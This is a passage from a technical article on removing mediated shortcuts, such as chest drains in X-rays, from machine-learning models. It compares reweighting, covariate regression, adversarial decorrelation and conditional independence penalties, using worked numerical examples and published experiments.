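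Even hospital identity can be a mediator in some datasets. If small hospitals send their severe pneumonia cases to a large one, the disease affects where the patient has the X-ray (pneumonia → hospital → image). The scanner's markings would then predict pneumonia much as a chest drain predicts a collapsed lung, and the correlation would change if the hospitals changed their transfer policy.

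## What do methods aimed at confounders remove, and what do they leave?

Developers have many methods for removing the influence of a confounder, such as the hospital in a pneumonia model. These methods can fail on a mediated shortcut, either because developers listed only confounders and so never recorded the mediator, or because they recorded it but used an operation that is wrong for it.

A numerical version of the chest-drain example shows how much the operation matters. Let Y be the severity of a lung disease and Z the intensity of treatment. The model sees two features of an X-ray, L for how bad the lungs look and T for how much treatment is visible:

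- Z = Y + noise
- L = Y + noise
- T = Z + noise

Y and the three noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting Y, first in the original data and then after somebody randomizes treatment without changing its mean or variance.

| What the developer does | Resulting rule | Original data | Treatment randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or corrects for confounders only | 0.4L + 0.2T | 0.40 | 0.64 |
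| Reweights the data to make Y and Z independent | L/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Subtracts the average prediction for each value of Z | 0.4L + 0.2T − 0.4Z | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Trains the model to make predictions uncorrelated with Z | 2L/7 − T/7 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Adds Z as a control variable, then averages over it | L/3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Always guesses zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Correcting for confounders only

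Back-door adjustment averages over a set of variables, S, that blocks every non-causal path from D to C. If D affects nothing in S, then

P(c | do(d)) = Σ_s P(c | d, s) × P(s).

The earlier model flags 92% of collapsed lungs and 18% of other images. The adjustment uses the overall share of smokers for both groups, which is 40% if half the patients have a collapsed lung. The flag rates become 90% and 20%, so the gap loses the 4 points that come from smoking but keeps the 32 that come from drains. The example in the table has no confounder, so the adjustment changes nothing there.

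This is deliberate, because the adjustment is supposed to preserve everything that D causes. *Regression and Causality* (2020) gives the usual rule that S must not contain any effect of D, which excludes mediators. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) describes two possible causal graphs in which one control variable has the same role, but a second is a confounder in one graph and a mediator in the other. If it is a mediator, the analyst must leave it out. Observational data usually can't show which graph is correct, so someone has to decide from other knowledge which variables to adjust for.

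Some researchers leave mediators off their list of possible shortcuts. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, consider two sources of spurious correlation, a hidden common cause and conditioning on a common effect. They mention that a label might determine a digit's color in an image, which would make color a mediator, but they don't include this as a third source. They reject the hidden common cause because it doesn't fit their experiments, and instead treat the network's internal representation as a common effect of the label and the color.

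The remedy is to weight each image by 1/P(C | S), where C is the features that the model should use and S here is the spurious ones. This makes C and S independent, so it could also weaken a mediated shortcut. The omission does more harm earlier, when a hospital decides what to record, because no later calculation can use the drains if the hospital records only scanners, sites and demographics.

### Reweighting and resampling

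Suppose half of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and drains appear in 90% of those images and 10% of the others. Then 450 images show a collapsed lung with a drain, 50 show a collapsed lung without one, 50 show only a drain, and 450 show neither. We can weight each image by P(Y) / P(Y | Z), where Y is whether the lung is collapsed and Z is whether there is a drain. The weight is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the two common combinations and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the two rare ones. Each combination then counts as 250 images, so the drain no longer predicts a collapsed lung in the weighted data.

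This calculation is the same whether Z is a confounder or a mediator. It does require that somebody recorded the drain and decided to treat it as a nuisance, meaning a variable whose relationship with the target may change.

Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, study a more general version called causal bootstrapping, which Max Little and Reham Badawy proposed in 2019. It resamples the images of each class so that they look like a sample from P(x | do(y)), the distribution of images if somebody set the label. The weights depend on the causal graph. For class c:

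- If U is a recorded confounder, each image with label c gets a weight proportional to 1 / P(y = c | u).
- If the confounder is hidden but Z is a recorded mediator, an image with original label y′ gets a weight proportional to P(z | y = c) / P(z | y′). Images of both original labels can enter the new class.

Setting the label removes the arrows into Y but keeps the path Y → Z → X. This is fine when Z is a biological marker of the disease, the mediator Gowda and colleagues have in mind, but it would be a serious problem if Z were a treatment such as a drain.

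With the 1,000 X-rays above, the second formula gives a "collapsed lung" class in which 90% of images show a drain but only half show a collapsed lung. In the other class, 10% show a drain and half also show a collapsed lung. The drain is now the only useful clue, because the formula assumes that the disease affects the image only through the mediator and so discards the direct evidence in the lungs. If we instead enter the drain as U in the first formula, we get the balanced data we wanted, even though the drain is not a confounder.

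Gowda and colleagues tested causal bootstrapping on the detection of atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, in chest X-rays from two hospitals. The hospital matched the label in 95% of training images. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.58 on test data without this correlation and 0.09 when the correlation was reversed, which means it usually ranked images without atelectasis above images with it. With causal bootstrapping, the AUC was 0.73 in both tests. Simply upsampling the rare combinations of hospital and label did about as well (0.74 and 0.76). On images from a third source, both methods had an AUC of about 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary network.

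Gowda and colleagues generated the data for this experiment by choosing the label first and then choosing the hospital according to the label, so the hospital is a mediator, like the background in Waterbirds. Their causal graph has an arrow from the hospital to the disease, which would make the hospital a confounder. The weights still worked because they depend only on the joint distribution. This is good evidence that reweighting can remove a mediated shortcut, although the paper presents it as evidence about confounding.

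Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, start from a model that fits mediators more naturally. In each environment D, the label helps determine the nuisance, and the two together determine the image:

p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) × p_D(z | y) × p(x | y, z).

Only p(z | y), the distribution of the nuisance z given the label y, changes between environments. Puli and colleagues weight the data by p(y) / p(y | z) to create what they call the nuisance-randomized distribution, in which y and z are independent.

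They also show that reweighting may not be enough, because some features mix the target with the nuisance. Suppose Y and Z are independent after reweighting, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the image shows only their sum, Y + Z. The best guess for Y is half the sum, with a mean squared error of 0.5. At a hospital where Z = −2Y, the sum is −Y, so the model's guess is −Y/2. Its error rises to 2.25, compared with 1 for always guessing zero.

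If the image also contains a noisy measurement of Y − Z, the model can add the two features to get 2Y plus noise, which doesn't depend on Z. But ordinary training on the reweighted data will rely mostly on the more precise feature, so Z won't cancel. Puli and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that pushes the model towards an internal representation which, together with the label, is independent of the nuisance in the reweighted data.

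In their tests, they reversed the correlation between nuisance and label from 90% in one direction to 90% in the other:

| Task | Recorded nuisance | Ordinary training | Reweighting and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 1s in two colors | Most intense pixel | 10% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | Edge of the picture | 66% | 83% |
| Pneumonia on X-rays from two sources | Edge of the X-ray | 37% | 61% |

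For the digits, no model can score above 75% without using color. A bird model trained on data with no correlation between bird and background scored 90%, so the method closed most of the gap between ordinary training and that score. The pneumonia result is less impressive, since guessing scores 50%, but ordinary training did worse than guessing. Nobody had to label each background or scanner, because the edge of the picture contained enough information about them.

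The method also lowers accuracy on new data with the original correlation, from 91% to 85% for the birds and from 89% to 75% for pneumonia. The table for the lung disease shows the same trade-off. The error rises from 0.40 to 0.50 in the original data but stays at 0.50 when treatment changes.

Reweighting needs examples of every combination of drain and disease. If only one collapsed lung in 1,000 lacked a drain, and only one healthy lung in 1,000 had a drain, each of these exceptions would get about 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary image, and the model could easily learn their peculiarities. If there were no exceptions at all, no weights could separate the drain from the disease.

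Puli and colleagues also assume that p(x | y, z) is the same everywhere, which may be false for drains. In our 1,000 X-rays, the reweighting counts each collapsed lung without a drain nine times as much as one with a drain. If doctors leave only small collapses untreated, the reweighted data will contain a larger share of small collapses than the emergency department where doctors will use the model. The model should still do better there than one that relies on drains.

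### Subtracting the covariate or penalizing correlation

Regressing a covariate out means estimating the average prediction for each value of the covariate and subtracting it. Developers can do the same to the model's internal features. The resulting predictions no longer correlate with the covariate, but this does not prove that the shortcut has gone.

It isn't proof for a mediated shortcut. In the lung example, ordinary training gives the rule 0.4L + 0.2T. Patients with more intensive treatment also have more severe disease, so the average prediction for a given Z is 0.4Z, half from the visible treatment and half from the lungs. Subtracting all of it reverses the shortcut, so an extra unit of treatment lowers the prediction by 0.2 instead of raising it by 0.2. Because the two effects are equal in size, both rules have an error of 0.64 when treatment is randomized. The subtraction also makes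 predictions on the original data much worse.

Training with a penalty has a similar result. In adversarial training, for example, a second network learns to recover the covariate from the model's predictions or internal features, and the model learns to prevent this. If the penalty is strong enough to remove all correlation between the predictions and treatment, the lung model learns 2L/7 − T/7, which uses the visible treatment to cancel the part of the lung signal that correlates with treatment. Adding a drain to a patient's X-ray would still change the prediction, but in the opposite direction.

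(A penalty that applies only among patients with the same disease severity would avoid this problem here.)

### The bias that decorrelation leaves

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* why uncorrelated predictions can still be wrong. Their example is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. A covariate such as sex or age can affect the outcome through the brain or by a direct route, for instance through social habits. A "mediated" effect here runs from the covariate through the input to the outcome, whereas the drain lies between the target and the input.

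They assume that the contributions of the input X and the covariate Z add up:

E[Y | X, Z] = β₀ + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z).

Here β₀ is the average outcome, and f_X and f_Z each average zero. A network that sees only X and minimizes squared error learns E[Y | X]. To find this, we average the equation over the values of Z that go with a given X. After we subtract β₀, the network's estimate of the input's contribution is

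f̂_X(X) = f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X].

The last term is the omitted variable bias. The network predicts the covariate Z from the scan X and adds Z's direct contribution to that of the brain. The bias is zero if Z has no direct effect or if X contains no information about Z.

For a worked example, let Z be age, X a brain measurement and Y alcohol use, with

- X = Z + noise
- Y = X + Z + noise

where Z and the noise terms again have mean 0 and variance 1. The true f_X is X, but the best guess for Z given X is X/2, so the network learns 1.5X. If the direct effect of age later disappears, this rule has an error of 1.5, while the rule X would have an error of 1.

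Pfeuffer and colleagues then split f_X into a mediated part, E[f_X(X) | Z], and a residual part, which is whatever remains. In the example, the mediated part is Z and the residual is X − Z, the amount by which a person's brain differs from what is typical for their age. Regressing age out of the network's prediction gives 1.5X − 1.5Z, or 1.5(X − Z). This doesn't correlate with age, and the mediated part has gone. But the coefficient should be 1, so the estimate is still 50% too high. The general result of regressing out Z is

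f̂_X(X) − E[f̂_X(X) | Z] = residual part + bias − E[bias | Z],

and the last two terms generally don't cancel.

Imposing the constraint during training doesn't solve this either. If X is the scan's only feature, a constant is the only rule whose average is the same at every age. Suppose the scan also has a second feature, W = Z + separate noise of variance 1, which has no effect on alcohol use. The network can then satisfy the constraint with (X − W)/2, which gives an irrelevant brain feature a coefficient of −½. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that whenever some of the input's effect is mediated, the constrained solution differs from both f_X and its residual part.

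If age instead affects alcohol use *only* through the brain, with Y = X + noise, ordinary training correctly learns the rule X, with an error of 1. Regressing out age leaves X − Z and doubles the error to 2. There was no omitted variable bias to remove, so this step removed only useful information.

Pfeuffer and colleagues recommend estimating the covariate's contribution explicitly:

1. Train a network on one part of the data.
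2. Keep its internal features, and refit only the last layer on another part, with Z as an additional predictor.
3. Swap the roles of the parts and average the resulting models, so that all the data contribute.
4. To predict for a new scan, average the prediction over the distribution of Z.

The separate data matter because a flexible network can memorize the covariate's contribution in the training sample, and the refit then can't assign it correctly. The averaging in the last step matters too. When Gowda and colleagues gave a network the hospital as an extra input without averaging over it, the network scored only 0.59 on data without the correlation and 0.08 when they reversed the correlation, about the same as the ordinary network.

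In the age example, the method estimates a coefficient of 1 for both X and Z, so it recovers f_X. Developers who also want to remove the mediated part can subtract it afterwards, which gives X − Z with the correct coefficient.

Pfeuffer and colleagues checked their theory on simulated images with three strips of varying brightness. One strip partly follows the covariate but doesn't affect the outcome, another partly follows it and affects the outcome, and the third affects the outcome independently of the covariate. They generated 50 training sets at each sample size. With their method, the error in estimating f_X shrank towards zero as the sample grew, however strong the covariate's direct effect was. Without control variables, the estimate stayed biased even with more data, and the bias grew with the strength of that effect. Removing the correlation from the finished model didn't help.

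In the simulation, the method can't recover f_X when a strip encodes the covariate perfectly, because the data then can't show whether the strip or the covariate matters. It also corrects only part of the bias when the recorded covariate is noisy, and a larger sample doesn't help.

They then used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, training on 14,617 people and testing on 4,505. They resampled the data so that heavy drinking was related to sex, which they treated as the signal. In some training sets, they also made drinking related to age, which they treated as the confounder. In the test data, drinking had no added relationship with age. An ordinary network had an AUC of about 0.70 when trained without the age correlation and about 0.62 when trained with it. Controlling for age recovered most of the difference, as long as the two training stages used separate data.

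This supports the control-variable method but doesn't test all of the theory's claims. The comparison on brain scans didn't include adversarial training or the other decorrelation methods, so the case against them rests on the proofs and the simulation. The choice of signal is also artificial. Pfeuffer and colleagues introduce the problem with a network that predicts alcohol misuse for any male-looking brain, but in this test the network is supposed to detect sex. When they controlled for sex as well, most of the predictive power disappeared, as it should have.

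The bias formula uses averages and doesn't depend on the direction of the arrows, so it also applies to the lung disease example. There, E[Y | L, T, Z] = L/3 + Z/3. A model given only the X-ray has to infer Z from L and T, so its predictions depend on the visible treatment. If we control for Z and then average over it, we get L/3, and the error stays at 0.56 whatever doctors do. This is slightly worse than the 0.50 from reweighting because the model learned its weight for the lungs with the treatment as another input. A method designed for confounders can therefore handle a mediated shortcut, as long as somebody records the mediator and the X-ray doesn't reveal it perfectly.

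### Bad controls

The opposite mistake is to adjust for a mediator that carries information we want to keep. In econometrics, this is one form of the "bad controls" problem. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2024) describes a bad control as a variable that, when added to a regression, creates an unintended gap between the coefficient and the effect it is meant to represent.

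A standard example is the effect of education on wages. Suppose office jobs pay $30 an hour and manual jobs pay $20, regardless of education, and that 80% of graduates but only 20% of other people have office jobs. If nothing else differs between the groups, education raises the average wage from $22 to $28. Graduates earn no more than other people in the same type of job, so a researcher who controls for job type will conclude that education has no effect on wages. But education does raise wages by $6 an hour, entirely by making people more likely to have office jobs.

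*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this over-control bias and points out that controlling for an effect of the mediator also causes it. If office workers get parking permits, controlling for permits would hide some of the benefit of education. *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021) warns that software can select bad controls when it chooses the variables. A mediator is easy to select by mistake because it usually correlates with both the supposed cause and the outcome.

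Controlling for a mediator can also make an effect appear where none exists. In the earlier trial of job-search workshops, suppose the workshops help people find work, but neither workshops nor work affects depression, which depends only on health. Health also helps people find work, which makes employment a collider between workshops and health. Among people who found work, those who did so without a workshop will tend to be healthier, so the workshops will appear to cause depression.

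Whether a control is bad depends on what we want to estimate. For the model that flags collapsed lungs, the disease has a total effect of 70 percentage points on the flag rate among non-smokers. If half of all patients have drains and we put drains into the back-door formula, we get

(0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%) − (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%) = 30 points.

This is a bad estimate of the total effect, but it correctly describes how well the model would separate sick from healthy patients if doctors assigned drains at random, which is more useful to someone worried that treatment will change.

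The same reweighting is harmful if the mediator is stable. Suppose Z in the lung example is the displacement of the windpipe, and T is how displaced it looks on the X-ray. Reweighting would again raise the error from 0.40 to 0.50. The relationship between the disease and the windpipe comes from anatomy, so the error would rise at every hospital, with no benefit.

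## What has to hold for a mediated shortcut to be removed?

The decorrelation methods in the last section did badly on the lung example because they removed too much. Treatment correlates with disease, so predictions that don't correlate with treatment can't track the disease closely. Developers need a requirement that a good predictor can meet, and the right one depends on where the mediator lies. For a mediator between the target and the input, such as a chest drain, we can require the prediction to carry no information about the mediator beyond what the true target accounts for. For a mediator between a feature and the target, such as the intensive treatment of asthmatics, it is better to change what the model predicts.

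### Independent overall, or given the target?

Let Ŷ be the prediction, Y the target and B the shortcut variable. Developers can impose either of two requirements:

- Marginal independence: P(Ŷ | B) = P(Ŷ), so the prediction carries no information about the shortcut variable.
- Conditional independence given the target: P(Ŷ | Y, B) = P(Ŷ | Y), so the prediction carries no such information among cases with the same true target.

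Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and doctors have inserted drains in 400 of them and in 50 of the others. A perfect classifier flags 400 of the 450 patients with drains (89%) and 100 of the 550 without (18%). It violates marginal independence because these rates differ. It still satisfies the conditional requirement, because it flags every patient with a collapsed lung and nobody else, with or without a drain.

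The causal graph shows why the conditional requirement is the right one. The disease affects both the look of the lungs and the use of a drain, and both of these affect the image. Two paths connect the lungs to the drain:

- lungs ← disease → drain, a fork, which we block by conditioning on the disease
- lungs → image ← drain, a collider, which stays blocked unless we condition on the image

The look of the lungs therefore correlates with the presence of a drain across all patients, but not among patients with the same disease status. The same is true of any prediction that depends only on the lungs.

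Such a prediction can't be marginally independent of the drain unless it is useless. If a classifier uses only the lungs and flags a share s of the collapsed ones and a share f of the others, its flag rates for patients with and without drains differ by (s − f) × (0.89 − 0.18). This difference is zero only if s = f, so that the classifier flags patients without a collapsed lung as often as patients with one.

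The alternative is to treat a drain as a reason not to flag a patient. A classifier could flag every collapsed lung without a drain but only a fifth of those with one, so that it flags 18% of patients both with and without drains. This is the most accurate way to achieve marginal independence here, but it is right for only 68% of patients.

The conditional requirement also protects the classifier against changes in treatment policy. For any classifier,

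P(Ŷ | Y = y) = Σ_b P(Ŷ | Y = y, B = b) × P(B = b | Y = y).

A new policy changes the last factor. If the other factor is the same for every b, we can take it out of the sum, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The share of collapsed lungs that the classifier flags then doesn't depend on how often doctors use drains. By contrast, the earlier model flags 90% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 50% of those without, so it flags 82% of all collapsed lungs if 80% have drains, but only 58% if 20% do.

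In the numerical lung example, the best linear rule that meets the conditional requirement is L/2, the same rule that reweighting gave.

Kavak and colleagues prove a more general result about the stable, indirect and spurious parts of a predictor's behavior. If the target causes the input, and the predictions are independent of all mediators and confounders given the target, the indirect and spurious parts are both zero. They point out that a constant prediction also meets this condition, so the model must still be trained to predict the target.

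### Two theorems that seem to disagree

Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence requirement is right for every attribute, whether the target causes it, shares a cause with it or correlates with it through selection. This conflicts with Kavak and colleagues' conclusion that developers needn't distinguish between mediators, confounders and selection because conditional independence given the target deals with all of them.

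Both results are correct. Kavak and colleagues assume that the target causes the input, as a disease causes changes in an X-ray. The theorem by Kaur and colleagues covers the opposite case, where the features the model should use cause the target.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that shows why the causal direction matters. A model predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will mark it as helpful. The text affects the readers' votes, so the input causes the target. Whether the review is positive shouldn't affect the prediction, but books may get both more positive reviews and more helpful votes than other products, which would make product type a confounder.

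Suppose half of the reviews are well written, half are about books, and the two are independent. Readers mark a review as helpful if it is well written or about a book. Book reviews are positive 90% of the time, and other reviews 10% of the time.

A sensible model flags the well-written reviews. Half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are well written, so the model meets the marginal requirement. But among the reviews that readers marked as helpful, it flags 53% of the positive ones and 91% of the negative ones. A helpful negative review probably isn't about a book, so it probably got its votes for being well written. The conditional requirement would therefore penalize the model for correctly flagging well-written reviews.

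The path in the graph is writing → votes ← product → sentiment. The votes are a collider, so conditioning on them creates a correlation between writing and sentiment. If the target instead causes the intended features, it is the middle of a fork or chain on every such path, so conditioning on it blocks them all.

An appendix by Kaur and colleagues works out this other direction, and the result agrees with Kavak and colleagues. The table shows when the prediction should be independent of the shortcut variable:

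| Source of the correlation between shortcut variable and target | Intended features cause the target | Target causes the intended features |
|---|---|---|
| The target affects the shortcut variable | Given the target | Given the target |
| A common cause affects both | Overall | Given the target |
| Selection depends on both | Given the target, under an extra assumption | Given the target |

The top row covers a mediator between the target and the input. The conditional requirement applies there in both directions, so the apparent conflict concerns confounders, not this kind of mediated shortcut.

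Veitch and colleagues reach the same requirements by a different route. They call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to a variable Z if changing Z, with all else fixed, would never change its prediction. That is, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) is the input we would have seen if Z had been z. Ordinary data don't include both versions of the same input, so they prove which independence condition every such predictor must satisfy. If the target causes the input, the prediction must be independent of Z given the target. If the input causes the target, and Z and the target are confounded, the prediction must be marginally independent of Z. Their graphs don't include an arrow from the target to Z, so they don't cover the drain.

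They do consider a case where the input is the mediator. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful, so sentiment affects the helpfulness votes through the text. A counterfactually invariant model can't use the extra detail, even if readers everywhere appreciate it. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a model is therefore not always the best choice, even for someone who cares only about worst-case performance. The earlier example in which sex affects a diagnosis through the brain has the same structure.

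### Experiments with right and wrong penalties

Developers usually impose independence by adding a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Veitch and colleagues measure dependence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. For a shortcut variable Z with values 0 and 1, the marginal penalty is the MMD between the distributions of the model's outputs for cases with Z = 0 and Z = 1. The conditional penalty is the sum of these distances, computed separately for each value of the target.

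They tested both penalties on the language model BERT, using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. In one test, they altered the spelling of common words such as "the" so that it correlated with the review's score. They treated the score as a cause of the text, because people write a review to explain their score. The theory calls for the conditional penalty in that case. When they then switched the spelling in each review, the predicted score changed in 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and in 2.8% with the best version of the marginal one. A strong marginal penalty also reduced accuracy.

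Another test swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. Some models predicted whether readers found a review helpful, and others predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which reflects a cause of the text. For each task, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swap. The marginal penalty made the models that predicted the tag more sensitive to it. The matching penalties also gave the best accuracy when the correlation between sentiment and the target changed, but they reduced accuracy somewhat on data like the training data.

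These experiments created their correlations through selection and an imitation of confounding. Kaur and colleagues provide a test with a mediator. They used small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in five categories, and made the lighting depend on the category. The path is therefore category → lighting → image. The correlation between lighting and category was 0.90 in one training environment and 0.95 in the other, but zero in the test environment. They compared several versions of the penalty:

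| Where predictions must be independent of lighting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 65.5% |
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each category | 79.7% |
| Within each category in each environment | 85.4% |

The versions that condition on the category did best, as expected from the graph. Conditioning on the environment as well helped further because the environments contain different toys. Similarly, if one hospital inserts more drains and also treats patients with larger collapses, drained patients will tend to have larger collapses even among patients with the disease. A good predictor may then meet the conditional requirement within each hospital but not in the combined data.

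Even the wrong penalties improved on ordinary training here, but they were sensitive to λ. When Kaur and colleagues strengthened the penalty without conditioning on the category, accuracy fell below 40%, whereas it stayed about the same with the right penalty. In simpler simulated data, the conditional penalty did better for caused and selected attributes, and the marginal penalty did better for confounded attributes, as their theory predicts.

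The results on Waterbirds are less consistent. The background is a mediator, so the conditional requirement should work better, but the way developers enforce a requirement can evidently matter as much as the requirement itself. Of two methods that use MMD, the one with the conditional requirement reached 77.0% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, and the one with the marginal requirement reached 68.1%. Of two methods that use adversarial training, the conditional one reached 69.9% and the marginal one 78.5%. The method that Kaur and colleagues propose, which uses the conditional requirement, reached 84.5%.

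Kavak and colleagues focus on how to enforce conditional independence. MMD compares groups, so it is awkward to use when the target or the shortcut variable is continuous, such as the severity of a disease. They instead penalize *conditional distance correlation*, which measures whether, among cases with similar targets, pairs that differ more in the shortcut variable also tend to differ more in their predictions. Under mild conditions, it is zero only if the predictions and the shortcut variable are independent given the target, and it can detect nonlinear relationships.

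The memory needed for the standard calculation grows with the cube of the training batch size. Kavak and colleagues offer two versions that use less memory. One uses a sample of reference points, and the other rearranges the calculation so that memory grows only with the square of the batch size. The model needs the shortcut variable during training but not when it makes predictions.

One of their datasets consists of artificial images with two blurry spots. The target affects the brightness of both, but one is the signal that the model should use and the other is a spurious mediator. On test images without the spurious correlation, R² (the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain) was 0.281 after ordinary training and 0.759 with the penalty. A network trained on unbiased data reached 0.889, so the penalty closed 79% of the gap.

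The same penalty helped when the correlation had other sources. The table shows results for the version that samples reference points:

| Dataset and measure | Source of the shortcut | Ordinary training | With penalty | Unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spots (R²) | Mediator | 0.281 | 0.759 | 0.889 |
| Geometric shapes (R²) | Confounder | 0.417 | 0.688 | 0.757 |
| Faces (balanced accuracy) | Selection | 0.744 | 0.860 | 0.904 |
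| Waterbirds (balanced accuracy) | Mediator | 0.730 | 0.867 | 0.908 |

This supports the claim that one requirement can deal with all three sources when the target causes the input. It is weaker evidence that distance correlation is the best way to enforce it. The rival method CIRCE, which also penalizes conditional dependence, got 0.748 on the two spots, a difference within the variation between training runs. CIRCE did best on Waterbirds, with 0.894, but did worse than ordinary training on a language task.

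Both groups of researchers also had validation data that many developers lack. Kaur and colleagues chose settings such as λ with data that followed the test distribution, and Kavak and colleagues mostly used unbiased data for validation. A hospital that has only its own records would have to choose λ without knowing how well each setting works after treatment changes.

### Where the conditional requirement fails

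Like reweighting, the conditional requirement needs overlap: every value of the shortcut variable must occur with every value of the target, so P(B = b | Y = y) > 0. Without overlap, a model can rely entirely on the shortcut and still meet the requirement. Suppose every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain and no other patient does. Among patients with the same disease status, the drain never varies, so every prediction is independent of it, and a model that detects only drains would incur no penalty.

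Rare combinations cause a milder version of this problem. Veitch and colleagues calculate the penalty separately for each small batch of training examples, as is usual for neural networks. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, so almost half of all random batches of 64 images would contain none. Those batches cannot be used to measure whether the model treats waterbirds on land differently, so developers may need to include the rare combinations more often.

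The data must also include recorded values for the shortcut variable. Kavak and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a shape was large or small, using data in which its horizontal and vertical positions both correlated with its size. When they penalized dependence on both positions, moving the shape hardly affected the predictions. When they penalized dependence on only the horizontal position, the predictions depended less on both positions than after ordinary training, but some dependence remained.

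Errors in the target can make the requirement wrong even when the graph is right. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose the records give the wrong diagnosis for 10% of patients at random. Among patients recorded as healthy, 47% of those with drains have a collapsed lung, compared with 2% of those without. A model that detects the disease perfectly would therefore seem to depend on drains, and the penalty would push it away from the correct answer. Doctors insert drains because of the disease, not the recorded diagnosis, so conditioning on the record doesn't fully block the path.

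The derivation also assumed that the drain doesn't affect the lungs, but drains help collapsed lungs re-expand. Suppose a model that uses only the lungs flags 90% of untreated collapses and 70% of treated ones, because the treated ones are smaller. To meet the conditional requirement without missing more untreated patients, it would have to flag more of the treated ones, and the visible tube is the easiest way to recognize them. The penalty could then increase the model's reliance on the tube, which is the shortcut it was meant to remove.

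Even with perfect records and the right graph, independence applies to groups rather than individual patients. For example, a model could flag a collapsed left lung only if there is a drain, and a collapsed right lung only if there isn't. If half of all collapses are on each side and doctors treat both sides alike, the model flags half of the collapsed lungs with drains and half of those without. It meets the conditional requirement, but adding or removing a drain would change its answer for all of these patients. If doctors began to drain only right lungs, the model would miss every collapse.

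Veitch and colleagues therefore call their independence conditions necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, and consider this gap a basic limitation of observational data. Kavak and colleagues can prove that the condition is sufficient because they define stability in terms of average behavior. Developers who can edit images should also add and remove drains to check whether individual predictions change.

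Finally, enforcing the requirement may discard useful information. If an image shows only the sum of the target and a nuisance variable, Y + Z, as in an example from the last section, the requirement permits only a constant prediction, because any prediction that varies with the sum also depends on Z. According to Kavak and colleagues, Puli and colleagues consider the requirement too restrictive for internal representations. Kavak and colleagues reply that they restrict only the final prediction, and they accept the loss of information in exchange for stability. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much Z's relationship with the target is likely to change.

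### When removing information can help

Whether removing a shortcut helps depends on where the model will be used. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove this for methods that train a model's internal representation to be marginally independent of a sensitive attribute, such as age or sex. They ask whether such a method can be both effective, meaning that it removes sensitive information ordinary training would have kept, and harmless, meaning that it keeps everything in the input that helps predict the target in the test data.

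Their argument divides the input into features that come from the disease and features that come from the attribute:

1. They assume that ordinary training keeps information only if it helps to predict the target. If a method is effective, the attribute's features must therefore have added something useful in the training data.
2. If a method is harmless, the attribute's features must add nothing useful in the test data.
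3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, these can't both be true.

Removing the information can therefore improve accuracy only if its relationship with the target changes between training and use. The proof depends on how the input is divided, not on where the bias comes from, so the same reasoning should apply to chest drains. If the model stays in a hospital where doctors keep inserting drains as before, removing the drain's influence cannot improve the model's accuracy.

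Jones and colleagues then compared ordinary training with an adversarial method on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, using five datasets and eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. When the training and test data had the same distribution, the adversarial method did about as well as ordinary training or worse for both groups of patients in all eleven combinations.

They also added a bias to the training data for one group and tested on unaltered data. They tried three kinds of bias:

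- a presentation disparity, where the disease looks different in the two groups
- a prevalence disparity, where the disease is more common in one group
- an annotation disparity, where the labels follow different rules in the two groups

The adversarial method helped only with presentation disparities, and only when a patient's group was easy to tell from the images. Otherwise, it gave little benefit or did harm, and the losses were largest when the groups were hard to tell apart. Jones and colleagues suggest that in that case the features that reveal the group may be entangled with those that reveal the disease, so removing the group features also damages the disease features.

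The poor results for prevalence disparities fit the argument against marginal independence. If a disease is more common in one group, even a perfect diagnosis correlates with the group, and a method that removes this correlation has to make mistakes. The experiments are only indirect evidence about mediated shortcuts, because age and sex are not effects of the disease. Drains may be a favorable case for removal, since they are easy to see and are separate objects from the lungs, but this would need to be tested.

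### A mediator between a feature and the target

The pneumonia example, where intensive treatment lies between asthma and death, needs a different remedy. Suppose that, without the treatment, 20% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients would die. The treatment cuts each patient's risk to a quarter, and doctors give it to 90% of asthmatics and 10% of the others. The observed death rates are

- with asthma: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%
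- without asthma: 0.1 × 2.5% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.25%

A model that predicts death from these records will correctly learn that asthmatics die less often. In general, if x is what the model knows about a patient and T is the treatment,

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ_t P(Y = 1 | x, T = t) × P(T = t | x).

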